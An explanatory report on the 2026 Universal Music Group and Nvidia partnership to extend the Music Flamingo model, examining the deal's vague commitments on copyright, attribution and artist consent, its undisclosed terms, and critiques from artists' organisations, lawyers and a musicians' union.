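# Copyright, attribution and artist consent in the Universal Music and Nvidia AI partnership

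## What UMG and Nvidia announced in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 Universal Music Group (UMG), the world's largest record company, and Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for artificial intelligence, announced a partnership on what they call "responsible AI" for music. They plan to use UMG's catalogue to extend Music Flamingo, an Nvidia model that takes in a song and answers questions about it in text, so that listeners can search for music by how it sounds and what it is about. They also want to build tools for musicians. At the time, record labels were suing some AI companies for copying recordings without permission and signing deals with others.

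In their press release, Universal Music Group (2026) and Nvidia promise to protect artists' work, ensure attribution, respect copyright and involve artists in designing the tools. The words "consent", "licence" (in any spelling or form), "permission" and "opt-in" do not appear in the release, and "compensation" appears once, as an objective. The companies do not say in the release whether an artist can refuse to take part, or who pays whom for which recordings.

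A licence may still exist. The contract is private, and a company that hands its own recordings to a partner is presumably giving permission in some form. But UMG does use these words about other deals. In October 2025, it and Stability AI, a developer of generative models, promised "fully licensed" music tools, according to the law firm Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Universal Music Group (2026) called its deal with the audio-AI company ElevenLabs, announced in September 2026, a "multi-year licensing agreement" and described a platform on which fans could remix tracks from "participating artists".

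### The companies and the three strands of the deal

UMG's labels release recordings, and its publishing arm manages songwriters' rights. In March 2026, its chairman and chief executive, Lucian Grainge, cited a trade-body ranking to analysts that showed nine of the ten best-selling artists of 2025 were on its roster, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). Nvidia was the world's most valuable company when the partnership began, worth about $4.56 trillion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*. Most of that value comes from the processors that AI companies buy to train and run their models. Nvidia also develops its own models and had invested in ElevenLabs a few months before the partnership.

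The most concrete part of the deal is music discovery. Streaming services mostly recommend songs based on listeners' behavior. For example, people who like Taylor Swift tend to like Sabrina Carpenter, so a service plays one after the other. That example comes from *Music-Savvy AI Built at UMD*, the University of Maryland's account of Music Flamingo, a model its researchers built with Nvidia. A service that used the model could base recommendations on the music itself. The model's output for Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" gave a tempo of 125 beats per minute and the key of F major, and described a bright synth-pop production with a breathy vocal and lyrics that tell a story of rescue. Music Flamingo can process tracks of up to 15 minutes. Nvidia reports that it beats competing models on more than ten benchmarks, covering tasks such as naming instruments and transcribing lyrics. In Chinese lyrics,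 for instance, it got 12.9% of the words wrong, compared with 53.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The next strand, fan engagement, is much vaguer. The companies mention "interactive experiences" beyond playlists and search but do not describe any. They say artists would get tools to analyse and describe their own music, and fans would find songs by "emotional narrative and cultural resonance", which seems to overlap with the discovery strand.

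UMG and Nvidia also plan an "artist incubator" in which artists, songwriters and producers will help design and test new creation tools. The companies present it as an antidote to "AI slop", the industry's dismissive name for mass-produced, low-quality AI output. They do not say what the tools would do, including whether they would generate audio.

UMG's Music & Advanced Machine Learning Lab (MAML) had already trained models on Nvidia's computing infrastructure before the announcement. UMG will keep using that infrastructure to develop AI for its own business and creative work. The companies also plan "creative laboratories", partly at UMG's Abbey Road Studios in London and Capitol Studios in Los Angeles, where artists, songwriters, labels and publishers can give their views.

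### The commitments, one by one

The release mixes aims, research plans and promises about a product, and the difference is easy to miss at reading speed.

| Wording | Who said it | What kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "advancing human music creation and rightsholder compensation" | Release text | Aim: the "shared objectives" of joint research |
| "protect artists' work and ensure proper attribution of music-based content" | Release text | Research plan: the companies will "pursue new approaches" to it |
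| "extending the NVIDIA Music Flamingo model" | Release text | Product development, with no launch date |
| "establish a dedicated artist incubator" | Release text | Promise to set up a programme, with no opening date |
| "co-design and test new AI-powered tools" | Release text | Description of what artists will do in the incubator |
| "obtain in-depth feedback on product development" | Release text | Promise that Nvidia will consult UMG's artists |
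| "responsibly trained AI-driven business and creative processes" | Release text | UMG's plan for its own systems; "responsibly" has no definition |
| "protecting and respecting copyright and human creativity" | Lucian Grainge, UMG | Aim |
| "safeguards that protect artists' work, ensure attribution, and respect copyright" | Richard Kerris, Nvidia | Promise about a product: Music Flamingo extended with UMG's catalogue |

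The release mentions attribution twice, more firmly in one place than the other. In the body, the companies say they will look for new ways to ensure it, which suggests they have not yet solved the problem. Kerris, who runs Nvidia's media business, speaks of safeguards that will come with the product. The underlying research was at an early stage. After the announcement, the University of Maryland reported that the Music Flamingo team was "currently brainstorming" ways to recognise AI-generated music and pinpoint the copyrighted songs it lifts from. Yet UMG has kept repeating Kerris's sentence. Grainge quoted it in a memo to staff on 8 January, reproduced in full in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026), and again on the March call with analysts.

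The companies also don't define "attribution", which can mean crediting a song's performers and writers, detecting a copied passage, or estimating which training tracks influenced a piece of AI-generated music. Crediting mostly requires good records, while estimating influence is a hard research problem. The phrase "music-based content" is broad enough to cover either.

The incubator should be the easiest commitment to check because it will either open or not. But the companies did not say who would choose the artists, whether participants would earn anything, or what would happen if they disliked a tool. Co-design and feedback give musicians some influence over how a tool works, but not a right of consent, which would let them keep a recording or a voice out of it.

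### Who holds the copyright that the companies promise to respect

A recorded song normally involves two copyrights. One protects the composition (the melody and lyrics) and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other protects the sound recording, or master, of one particular performance, and a record label often owns or controls it. A singer who records a cover of an old song creates a new master of the same composition.

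ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026) puts UMG's catalogue at more than three million recordings and four million compositions. UMG does not always control both the recording and the composition of a song. Bad Bunny, for example, does not record for UMG, but its publishing arm represents his songwriting. A developer who wanted to use one of his tracks would need permission from UMG for the composition and from another rights holder for the recording. UMG and Nvidia describe their collaboration as involving a catalogue of "millions of tracks", which suggests recordings. The standard profile of UMG at the end of the release mentions "recordings and songs", but the companies do not say whether the deal covers compositions.

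A label can often license a recording without asking the singer because the label is the rightsholder. The artist typically transfers the copyright in the master to the label, or gives the label exclusive control of it for a long period, in return for an advance, promotion and a share of the income. However, some artists own their masters, and some contracts require the artist's approval for particular uses, such as advertisements. Copyright does not cover an artist's voice and likeness as such, and the law on them varies from place to place.

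If UMG owns a recording outright and the contract gives the artist no right of approval, UMG's agreement is enough for UMG and Nvidia to comply with copyright, and they could do so without asking the performer.

The Nvidia release doesn't mention consent, though UMG's executives have discussed it elsewhere. In October 2025, Grainge pledged not to license models that use an artist's voice, or build new songs from an artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. In a late January 2026 interview, Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026), Michael Nash said "There was no consent sought" when describing how Suno and Udio, music generators that UMG had sued, came to use its catalogue. Nash, UMG's chief digital officer, also spoke of asking artists to opt in to the services that UMG does license. One possible reason the release omits consent is that Grainge's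 pledge, as worded, concerns voices and new songs, and Music Flamingo produces neither.

### Training, analysis and generation

To train a model like Music Flamingo, developers collect recordings and pair each one with text, such as a description of the song or a question with its answer. Software converts the audio into numbers, and the model predicts the text piece by piece. The training program compares each prediction with the correct text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal values that determine what it produces. After millions of these adjustments, the model can describe songs that were not in the collection. Nvidia and the University of Maryland had already trained Music Flamingo on millions of songs before the partnership began.

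To do any of this, developers have to copy the recordings, and copyright law reserves copying to the rightsholder. A training licence permits this copying. AI companies in the United States often argue that they don't need a licence because of fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. UMG rejects that argument for its own catalogue. Nash described what Suno and Udio had done as "wholesale ingestion" of the copyrights that UMG's value depends on.

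A music generator also learns from recordings, but its output is audio. The user types a request, such as a sad country song with a female singer, and gets a finished track. That track can compete with the recordings in the training data for listeners and royalties. A written description of a Taylor Swift single's tempo and mood can't replace the single, so a record company has much less to fear from supporting a model that analyses music. However, training involves much the same copying in both cases.

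The partnership is also not clearly limited to analysing music, because its incubator exists to produce creation tools. Sreyan Ghosh, the Maryland doctoral student who led the work on Music Flamingo and planned to join Nvidia in 2026, told the university that streaming services might one day generate music to order, ethically, when the perfect song doesn't exist. Music Flamingo also writes the kind of accurate descriptions of recordings that developers of music generators need.

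It is also unclear what "extending" the model means. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia and UMG team up on ‘ethical AI’ for music* (2026) reported that the partners would train Music Flamingo on UMG's library of more than three million tracks. That is a natural reading of Kerris's phrase about extending the model "with UMG's unmatched catalog", but the phrase could equally mean that the partners would run the existing model over the catalogue, store the descriptions it writes, and let listeners search them. In that case, nothing from UMG's recordings would enter the model's weights. With further training, Nvidia would have a model that had learned from the catalogue, and who owned that model would matter a good deal.

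### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company has published the contract, and the release leaves out nearly all the terms that would settle such questions:

- The scope of any licence: which recordings it covers, whether it includes compositions, and whether it allows training, analysis, generation or some mixture of them.
- Money. Payment could run in either direction, since Nvidia gains access to music and UMG uses Nvidia's computing. The companies do not say whether artists would receive a share.
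- Duration. Grainge's memo two days later called the deal "a multi-year partnership", and he used the same phrase in March. He gave no number of years.
- Exclusivity. UMG described the collaboration as the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Partners With Nvidia on AI Music Creation, Discovery* (2026), but that leaves open whether Nvidia may make a similar deal with Sony or Warner.
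- Ownership of the extended model, and what happens to it when the partnership ends. A company can return or delete a set of recordings. It cannot easily take what a model has learned from them back out of the weights, so a contract would have to say whether Nvidia may keep using the model.
- Enforcement. The release names no auditor, no complaints procedure and no penalty, and Music Business Worldwide noted that it gave no technical details of how the protections would work.

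Some press coverage filled these gaps with claims the companies had not made. SoundGuys called the deal a "joint venture", although the release mentions no jointly owned company. Electronic Groove reported a strong emphasis on "copyright protection, attribution, and consent", but the release does not mention consent.

Music companies commonly keep prices secret, and a research collaboration in its first week may have had little else to disclose. Still, a company can describe how permissions work without publishing a contract. When UMG licensed its recordings to the remix app Hook in August 2026, ArtistDirect reported that artists and rightsholders would control how the app used their music, down to individual songs and app features.

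## The case UMG and Nvidia make for the partnership

UMG and Nvidia have not set out their reasoning in one place. Most of it comes from UMG's executives, in the press release, a staff memo, interviews and conference talks, and it runs roughly like this:

1. AI will change music whatever record companies do, so they should help shape it from the inside.
2. A model that describes songs leads listeners to existing music and adds no new tracks to compete with it.
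3. Search by sound, mood and meaning can help emerging artists more than recommendations based on listening habits.
4. AI tools get better when working musicians test them.
5. If the leading maker of AI chips commits to respecting copyright, other technology companies may follow.

If all of this is true, artists gain more from the partnership than they would if UMG did not take part. UMG has published figures on what listeners want and how little AI music they play, but neither company has offered any on what Music Flamingo does for artists.

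### "A seat at the dinner table"

UMG's strategy is based on the music industry's experience with file sharing. When Napster and similar services let people swap songs for free around 2000, the industry mostly fought them. Global revenues halved, Michael Nash told Billboard, and some people in the business wondered whether they could just "turn the internet off". UMG concluded that a company that opposes a technology doesn't stop it and loses the chance to influence what comes next. Nash argues that companies without that influence end up being harmed.

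Nash said this to explain why UMG sued Suno and Udio, after an interviewer asked whether it could have avoided doing so. He also called the strategy "defense into offense", meaning that UMG first asserts its rights, in court if necessary, and then negotiates products that it can earn money from. It sued Udio in 2024, settled in October 2025 and agreed to launch a licensed service with it. In Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at the AI versus artists narrative*, from April 2026, he called the defence of artists' rights a key part of "organizing a marketplace for ethical entrepreneurs". The logic is sound enough, since a developer has little reason to pay for music that its competitors take for nothing.

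Nash's best evidence is UMG's dispute with TikTok. In negotiations over the winter of 2023–24, TikTok proposed to pay for AI-generated tracks on the same basis as artists' music. UMG removed its catalogue and returned about three months later with what Nash calls some of the best AI protections it has in any agreement. The terms are private, and Billboard's interviewer suggested that UMG had been losing leverage as stars such as Taylor Swift found ways back onto the platform. If Nash is right about the outcome, though, UMG won those protections because it could withdraw its music, which is different from gaining influence by joining a partnership.

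The claim that AI will reshape music regardless rests mainly on history. At Nvidia's annual GTC conference in March 2026, Grainge appeared with Nvidia's Richard Kerris and said that every past technology had ended in "growth and joy and partnership", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge just became the first music exec*. He recalled predictions that synthesizers would be the end of orchestras. This is a rosy history for an industry that lost half its revenue to file sharing. The comparison with synthesizers is also weak, because a music generator, unlike a synthesizer, doesn't need a player. Andrew Sanchez, chief executive of UMG's partner Udio, made a similar point at a United Nations summit in July. He said the challenges of generative AI "are different from music inventions in the past" because they concern creation itself (Music Business Worldwide, *John Legend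 joins Universal Music, Udio, Stability AI, Splice and NVIDIA*, 2026).

UMG's own numbers also weaken the claim that AI is already transforming what people listen to. On the March call with analysts, covered by Music Business Worldwide, Nash sought to reassure investors by saying that people were uploading 60,000 AI tracks a day to streaming services, but that these made up less than 0.5% of what real listeners played. UMG can reply that the bigger changes will come in how people find and make music.

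### How UMG sets itself apart from other labels

In his 8 January memo to staff, which Music Business Worldwide printed in full, Grainge places UMG between two approaches he considers "equally flawed". Some people in the creative industries want nothing to do with AI. Others think it can no longer be held back and that the industry must accept "whatever AI models are released", ethical or not.

He is harshest on companies whose deals validate business models that fail to respect artists' work and that spread AI slop. He calls this "a grave disservice" to everyone who makes music or works in the business. He names no company, but it is hard to read this as being about anyone but Warner Music Group, which had settled with Suno and licensed music to it less than two months earlier, while UMG was still suing. UMG wants AI tracks to stay inside the service that made them. Suno's chief music officer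 attacked this "walled garden" approach the following month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026).

The memo presents the Nvidia partnership as an example of "market-led solutions" that benefit both sides. Its description of irresponsible models can also be used to judge the deal. Grainge says such models devalue artists, pay them inadequately, stifle their creativity and make it harder for them to reach fans. Nobody outside the two companies can check whether the Nvidia deal pays artists adequately, because the companies have published no terms. Grainge says all of UMG's AI agreements have protected artists and developed new sources of revenue, but he gives no amounts. He also has a commercial interest in making a rival's deal look irresponsible.

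### Describing songs instead of making them

Streaming services typically put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each rightsholder's share of plays. Suppose the pool is $100 and listeners play human artists' songs 100 times, so each play earns $1. If listeners also play AI tracks 25 times, and those plays count, every play earns 80 cents and the human artists get $80. UMG fought TikTok over this dilution. Music Flamingo produces text, so it adds no tracks that would take a share of the pool, and the artists keep their $100.

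Anyone can verify this part of the case by checking what kind of output the model produces. UMG also has some evidence that listeners prefer this sort of AI. It surveyed 28,000 people in 13 countries and found that 69% of music streamers were uninterested in AI artists, while 11% were interested. Among people open to AI in music, the most popular use was personalised playlists or customised music, at 35%. However, the survey is UMG's own, and the 35% category combines playlists of existing songs with altered versions of songs, which are very different products for a musician.

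However, a tool that adds no tracks can still shift money from some artists to others, because the pool doesn't grow just because people find songs they like better. In the example above, if total listening stays the same, a singer who gains ten plays through improved search gains $10 that other singers lose. Artists as a group earn more only if better discovery brings in new subscribers or leads existing ones to pay more. In his memo, Grainge looks forward to "enhanced premium tiers" for devoted fans, but he doesn't say that Music Flamingo will be part of them.

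A model can help others make music without making any itself. *Music Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, notes that better captions also support "the training of generative music models". UMG and Nvidia could have ruled out this use of anything the model learns or writes about UMG's catalogue, but they haven't said whether they did.

### Discovery by sound, mood and meaning

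Recommendations based on listening habits work worst for new artists. A streaming service can follow Taylor Swift with Sabrina Carpenter because many people already play both, but it has no listening data to help it recommend a singer nobody has played yet.

A description doesn't have this problem. If an unknown singer released a song that fit the description Music Flamingo gave of Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia", a service could run the model on the new song, compare the result with descriptions of what each listener already likes, and suggest the song to some of Swift's fans the same day. According to the University of Maryland, Sreyan Ghosh, who led the research, also imagines emerging artists using the technology to find and contact the people most likely to care about their work.

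The promise of discovery is the most attractive part of the companies' case for emerging artists, but it is almost entirely untested. Universal Music Group and Nvidia promise newcomers "unprecedented opportunities to be discovered" in their release, and the evidence they offer is Music Flamingo's benchmark results. Ghosh and colleagues mention recommendation as a possible application but don't test it. Human raters gave the model's captions 8.3 out of 10, against 6.5 for an earlier Nvidia model. That is a clear improvement in describing music, but a good description may not be enough to recommend a song, because two songs can share a tempo, mood and theme and one can still be dull.

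A streaming service could run a randomized experiment to find out whether the new descriptions help listeners discover little-known artists. It would use the descriptions to make recommendations for some listeners, keep the old system for the rest, and compare how often each group played and returned to those artists. Neither company has reported such a trial.

The results might disappoint. The model's developers acknowledge that it has a limited understanding of under-represented musical traditions, so it may give the worst descriptions to some of the musicians whom popularity-based systems already overlook. AI-generated songs also have moods and themes, so a system that ignores popularity would give the 60,000 AI tracks that arrive each day the same fresh start as a new human singer, unless the service first found a way to filter them out. The companies talk about extending the model with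 UMG's catalogue, but they don't say whether musicians on other labels, or on none, would benefit.

The partnership might help old music more than new music. At GTC, Grainge described telling a young artist that a song reminded him of "I'm Not in Love", the 1975 hit by the British band 10cc. The artist had never heard of it. Grainge wants AI to make such connections for a new generation of fans. The idea is appealing and probably good business for a company with decades of recordings, but fans who spend time discovering 10cc have less time to listen to new artists.

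### Tools that musicians have tested

The companies say in the release that hands-on work by artists in the incubator will lead to tools that "enhance originality and authenticity". This is plausible because musicians notice faults that engineers don't measure. Music Flamingo, for example, has trouble recognising fine details of piano technique, a weakness a pianist would notice within minutes. Musicians also know which studio jobs are tedious enough to hand over and which they want to keep.

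Executives from both companies describe the tools as helpers. At the July summit, Kerris described AI "more as an actionable assistant rather than a replacement" and invited musicians to play with it and break it. Nash said his faith was in what artists express through the tools. Grainge has quoted a songwriter colleague who imagined an AI tool like "collaborating with yourself on your best day", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on AI, Spotify*. None of them cited a tool that had improved because artists tested it.

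The nearest thing to evidence is "Now and Then", a Beatles song that Grainge likes to cite. AI helped recover John Lennon's original vocal, then Paul McCartney added bass and Ringo Starr added drums. The song is a good example of musicians making something worthwhile with AI, but they used the software in the ordinary way, so it doesn't show that including musicians in a design programme produces better software.

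Even an excellent tool would do little about AI slop, despite the promise of an "antidote" in the release. Nash told analysts that most AI uploads were either slop or "fraud fodder", tracks that people post to collect royalties from fake plays. The streaming service Deezer identified 85% of its streams of AI-generated music as fraudulent. People running such schemes don't need original music and will keep using whatever generator is cheapest.

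### Nvidia as an example to other technology companies

Grainge said in the release that Nvidia was "choosing to take a leadership position in the tech industry" on responsible AI, and called this "critically important". He didn't explain how Nvidia's example would spread. One possible argument is that much of the AI industry depends on Nvidia's chips and pays attention to what it does, so if a company of that size works with rightsholders, smaller developers will find it harder to call this impractical. But nothing in the release obliges Nvidia's chip customers to license the music they train on.

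UMG has some experience of spreading a rule through the industry. Nash says that after the TikTok dispute, protection against AI dilution became a focus of many of its agreements with streaming services. Grainge cites the earlier example of YouTube, which music companies once complained about bitterly over payment and which is now one of UMG's biggest customers. In both cases UMG got what it wanted by bargaining with a company over money and specific terms. It has no such leverage over a developer who only hears that Nvidia has promised to respect copyright.

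Nvidia also invested in a startup that UMG was suing. In November 2025, less than two months before the partnership, Nvidia's venture capital arm joined a $250 million funding round for Suno, according to the startup's announcement, *The Future of Music is Already Here*. Venture funds don't endorse everything their companies do. Still, another technology company looking to Nvidia for guidance would have gotten a mixed message from seeing it invest in Suno and then partner with the label suing Suno. At GTC, Grainge told Kerris that artists need respect and that "you respect them as well", according to Music Week's *Sir Lucian Grainge shares UMG's AI ambitions at Nvidia's GTC event*.

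The best sign that the norm is spreading came in September 2026, when Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs, another company Nvidia has invested in, jointly announced ElevenLabs' first licence with a major label. But ElevenLabs had already made licensing deals with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which represents independent labels, before UMG and Nvidia announced their partnership, as Music Business Worldwide reported in January. UMG had also signed agreements with Udio, Stability AI, Klay and Splice by then. AI companies were already starting to pay for music, so Nvidia may have followed that trend more than led it.

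## The objections of artists' advocates and legal commentators

Artists' organisations have said a lot about UMG's AI strategy but little about Nvidia. They mainly criticise UMG's October 2025 deal with Udio and similar deals by other labels. Some of their complaints apply equally to the Nvidia partnership, but others apply only to AI that generates music, which Music Flamingo does not do.

### Promises too vague to break

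If Nvidia used Music Flamingo's descriptions of UMG recordings to train a music generator, many artists would feel betrayed, but it is unclear which promise Nvidia would have broken. It promised "safeguards that protect artists' work", and it could cite a filter that stops the generator from copying a melody too closely. Artists would also struggle to enforce the promise, because a press release normally gives them no contractual rights and they are not parties to the contract between UMG and Nvidia.

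Within days, SoundGuys called the announcement vague about the creation tools and said it was unclear how the model would work with UMG's catalogue.

Songwriters had already heard similar assurances about Udio. Music Creators North America, an alliance of songwriters' groups, said it could not accept UMG's word that artists would opt in until it had seen the whole deal in writing. It said past experience had made musicians "highly sensitive to promises without proof", according to the trade news site Complete Music Update. The UK's Council of Music Makers, a group of five organisations including the songwriters' body the Ivors Academy, sent the major labels questions about AI licensing in July 2023. More than two years later, the council said the questions "remain unanswered", Complete Music Update reported.

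The music lawyer Chris Castle warns about clauses that excuse a developer for "inadvertent" and small failures of its safeguards in The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist for musicians reading AI licences in general. He also warns about licences that let an artist withdraw a song but require the developer to retrain its model only twice a year. The song's influence could stay in the model for months, and perhaps permanently, because retraining may not remove it. A company could truthfully advertise "safeguards" under either contract.

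A lawsuit against Nvidia is another reason to want details. *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that journalists and podcasters sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it used their voices to train AI products without permission. These are only allegations, and the case concerns speech and an Illinois privacy law, but the plaintiffs are objecting to a lack of consent, and the UMG announcement does not use the word "consent".

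The companies' best reply is that the contract may be much stricter than the press release. UMG has a strong incentive to protect the recordings it owns, and it has shown that it will sue. This is a good answer where UMG and its artists have the same interests, but it is less reassuring to an artist who wants protection from a use that UMG approves.

In his October 2025 memo, which The Trichordist reprinted, Grainge said UMG would "only consider advancing AI products based on models that are trained responsibly". He didn't define "responsibly", but he condemned proposals to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. If Nvidia trained Music Flamingo on songs it had no permission to use, the partnership would be hard to reconcile with that earlier promise.

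### The incubator as a source of data

In January 2026, a contributor to IPKat, an intellectual property law blog, criticised the partnership's artist incubator. The contributor argued that artists who test a tool provide valuable data as well as opinions, and that Nvidia could use this data to improve its models. Since Nvidia already sells the chips that those models run on, it would gain control at every level, from chips to models to the standards that music tools follow.

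The point about data makes technical sense. Suppose a producer asks a tool for four bass lines, rejects three and rewrites the end of the fourth. The finished recording contains only the final bass line. A log of the session would also include the rejected lines and the producer's changes to the fourth. Developers use this kind of comparison to train models to produce what people prefer, and Nvidia can't get it from finished songs.

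The announcement supports part of this. Universal Music Group and Nvidia say that artists will test the tools in "real-world creative workflows" and that Nvidia will get "in-depth feedback" on its products. They do not say that anyone will record the sessions or train models on them, so that part is an inference, but they also don't rule it out or say who would own what the sessions produce. A similar risk in Castle's checklist is that some AI contracts give the developer ownership of any "insights" it learns from the music.

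The claim about control is also part fact and part prediction. Nvidia supplies both the computing and the model, and its investments in Suno and ElevenLabs mean it stands to gain from several competing approaches to AI music. But the evidence that it would set standards for music is thin. The companies say they will "set new standards for innovation", but that is a stock phrase in press releases. UMG also has other AI partners, and it could take its music and its artists' time to them if Nvidia demanded too much.

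The IPKat contributor also states that UMG's catalogue is already used to train Music Flamingo. The companies have not said so, and their word "extending" is ambiguous. According to Music Business Worldwide, Nvidia's researchers trained Music Flamingo on about two million songs and published it in November 2025, two months before the partnership. UMG recordings may well have been among those songs, but the announcement of a later partnership is not evidence that they were.

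It is also unclear whether the technology will be used only to analyze music. GAMMA, a University of Maryland research group whose members worked on Music Flamingo, describes the model as a system for "music understanding and generation". This may just be loose wording, since the published model produces text. Still, data from incubator sessions would be especially useful to anyone building a music generator.

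UMG and Nvidia could reply that artists can't shape a tool without revealing something about how they work. That is true, and some artists may consider it a fair trade for better software. But the companies could largely answer the objection by publishing a rule that lets Nvidia use the sessions to test a tool and requires each participant's agreement to train on them.

### When a label's interests differ from its artists'

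Labels and artists agree that AI companies should get permission before they train on music, but they disagree about whose permission is needed. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, told labels that "these rights are not yours to sell," according to Music Business Worldwide. She said artists' groups were asking labels for "the same courtesy" that labels demand from AI companies.

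The conflict is partly about money. If an AI company pays a label more than the label loses when AI music displaces some of its artists, the label gains overall but those artists do not. A label can also spread its risk across thousands of acts, while a singer has only one career. The conflict can exist even if everyone at the label acts in good faith.

Many musicians think this already happened with streaming. In the late 2000s, the major labels and Spotify designed a new way to license music largely to suit themselves, without consulting anyone else, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). Labels also received shares in streaming companies, and Castle says they never shared that value with publishers or songwriters. In a statement published by CIAM, an international council of music creators, the Latin American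 Alliance of Music Creators made the same comparison and demanded transparency about UMG's and Warner's deals with Udio, Suno and Klay.

The Music Artists Coalition, a US group founded by the artist manager Irving Azoff, responded to the Udio deal the day after UMG announced it. "Everyone talks about 'partnership,' but artists end up on the sidelines with scraps," Azoff said in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. The coalition asked for consent to training, a meaningful share of the revenue, and transparency about the deals, as Complete Music Update (2025) reported.

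The Council of Music Makers followed in November 2025 with *Action Required*, also a response to UMG's deals with Udio and Stability AI. It demanded that artists opt in before a label includes their music in any AI licence. It also wanted artists to control model training and outputs, and to receive a share of lump sums, equity and legal settlements. The council attacked press releases that claim to be "artist-centric" while "freezing artists and songwriters out". It was not writing about Nvidia, but the UMG and Nvidia announcement two months later used similar language, promising to place artists "at the center of responsible AI innovation".

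The broadest statement came in June 2026, when 31 organisations, including the Ivors Academy and the Music Artists Coalition, published an open letter about label and publisher deals in general. *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance, says that major companies are sending artists letters telling them they are in AI deals by default, and that new artists have to accept AI clauses to get a contract. When companies do ask for consent, they often ask only about the artist's voice and not about training, according to Music Week's report on the letter.

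The letter's legal argument is weaker for Music Flamingo than for a music generator. The signatories say that artists still hold many of the rights involved, including image and personality rights and moral rights, such as the right to object to a distorted version of their work. A model that imitates a singer might well infringe these, but for one that describes the singer's recording in text, the main question is who may allow the copying. If UMG owns the master, that is usually UMG, though there may be exceptions in older contracts. According to Music Business Worldwide, Billboard reported in April that clauses allowing AI training had begun to appear in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France. Labels may be adding them because they aren't sure the old wording is enough.

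The IFPI, the record industry's global trade body, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licences to protect artists and get them paid. Complete Music Update pointed out that this did not address the signatories' complaint. They wanted labels to ask artists first and tell them how the money would be split, and had not accused labels of being too lenient with AI companies.

In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union whose members include session players, sued UMG and Warner, alleging that the labels licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians. The labels' agreement with the AFM requires them to notify the union and pay the musicians when they put a recording to a new use, and the AFM says that training an AI generator is a new use. UMG replied that the clause applies only to new uses for which another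 AFM agreement already sets a rate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. If UMG is right, the musicians will have to negotiate payment for AI training in contract talks, which are already under way.

In their 2024 lawsuits, the labels accused Suno and Udio of replacing human artists and diluting artists' royalties. The union says the same labels are now letting those companies train on its members' work and keeping the money. In mid-September, the judge was still considering the labels' motions to dismiss the union's case, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If the case goes ahead, UMG may have to disclose its AI licences. The case does not concern Nvidia, but a ruling that training is a new use could matter if Nvidia trains Music Flamingo on recordings that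 the union agreement covers.

The strongest defence of UMG is that its deals also advance what artists want. *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, a Music Business Worldwide opinion piece, welcomed the Udio agreement because artists would opt in and be paid when a model trained on their music, terms that AI companies had called unrealistic. UMG and Nvidia have announced neither term, so a defence of the Udio deal doesn't automatically apply to their partnership. UMG can fairly say that a tool for finding songs needs fewer protections than a tool for making them, but that argument weakens if the incubator produces a music generator.

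### Musicians outside UMG

UMG can only license and protect music it has rights to. An independent musician whose songs are in an AI company's training data has no part in the partnership and gains nothing directly from its safeguards. Michael Nash argues that UMG needs influence over AI, but this doesn't help musicians UMG doesn't represent. Krystle Delgado, the lead lawyer in class actions against Suno and Udio, says independent artists "have been left without a seat at the table", according to WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville. Thousands of independent musicians have joined those cases.

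Deals with major labels could make it harder for independents to negotiate their own. An AI company has a limited budget for music, and independent publishers fear that the majors will take most of it before anyone else can negotiate, Complete Music Update reported. An independent musician also has little bargaining power, since a developer can easily do without one person's songs. A US bill, the Protect Working Musicians Act, would let independent musicians negotiate collectively with AI companies and streaming services. Its sponsor, Representative Deborah Ross, reintroduced it in May but said it would be difficult to pass this year, according to WUNC (2026).

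UMG's defenders say its deals set a precedent. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents more than two million creators, called the Udio agreement "a win for everyone in the copyright community". They are partly right, because paid licences weaken the excuse that licensing is impractical, and independent labels have obtained some deals through Merlin. But the precedent is much less useful when the price and terms are undisclosed.

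Music Flamingo might also help independent artists if its developers find a way to identify the songs that AI tracks copy, but how much it helps would depend on which songs it can check. If Nvidia compares suspicious tracks only with UMG's catalogue, it could miss a chorus copied from a singer who releases her own records, even if it catches one copied from Taylor Swift.

### The factual questions in dispute

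Some of this disagreement is about values. Even if UMG published the whole contract, people could still disagree about whether a label should ask an artist before using a recording it owns. But much of the argument turns on facts:

- Whose songs did Nvidia use to train Music Flamingo, and did it have permission?
- Will Nvidia train the model further on UMG's recordings, or only use it to describe them?
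- Can artists keep their music out, and can those in the incubator stop Nvidia from training on their sessions?
- If the deal brings in money, how much will reach artists, songwriters and session players?
- Can the promised technology trace AI-generated music to its sources, including songs that UMG doesn't control?
- Do licences with major labels lead AI companies to pay independents as well, or leave less money for them?

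## What lawsuits and licences have won for rightsholders since 2024

Angelo (2026) observed in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* that licences can turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. This happened with Udio, which UMG sued in 2024 and licensed in 2025. But labels have not generally moved from suing to cooperating. In September 2026, eight days after announcing its licence with ElevenLabs, UMG sued Suno for a second time. The new suit covers more than a hundred times as many recordings as the first.

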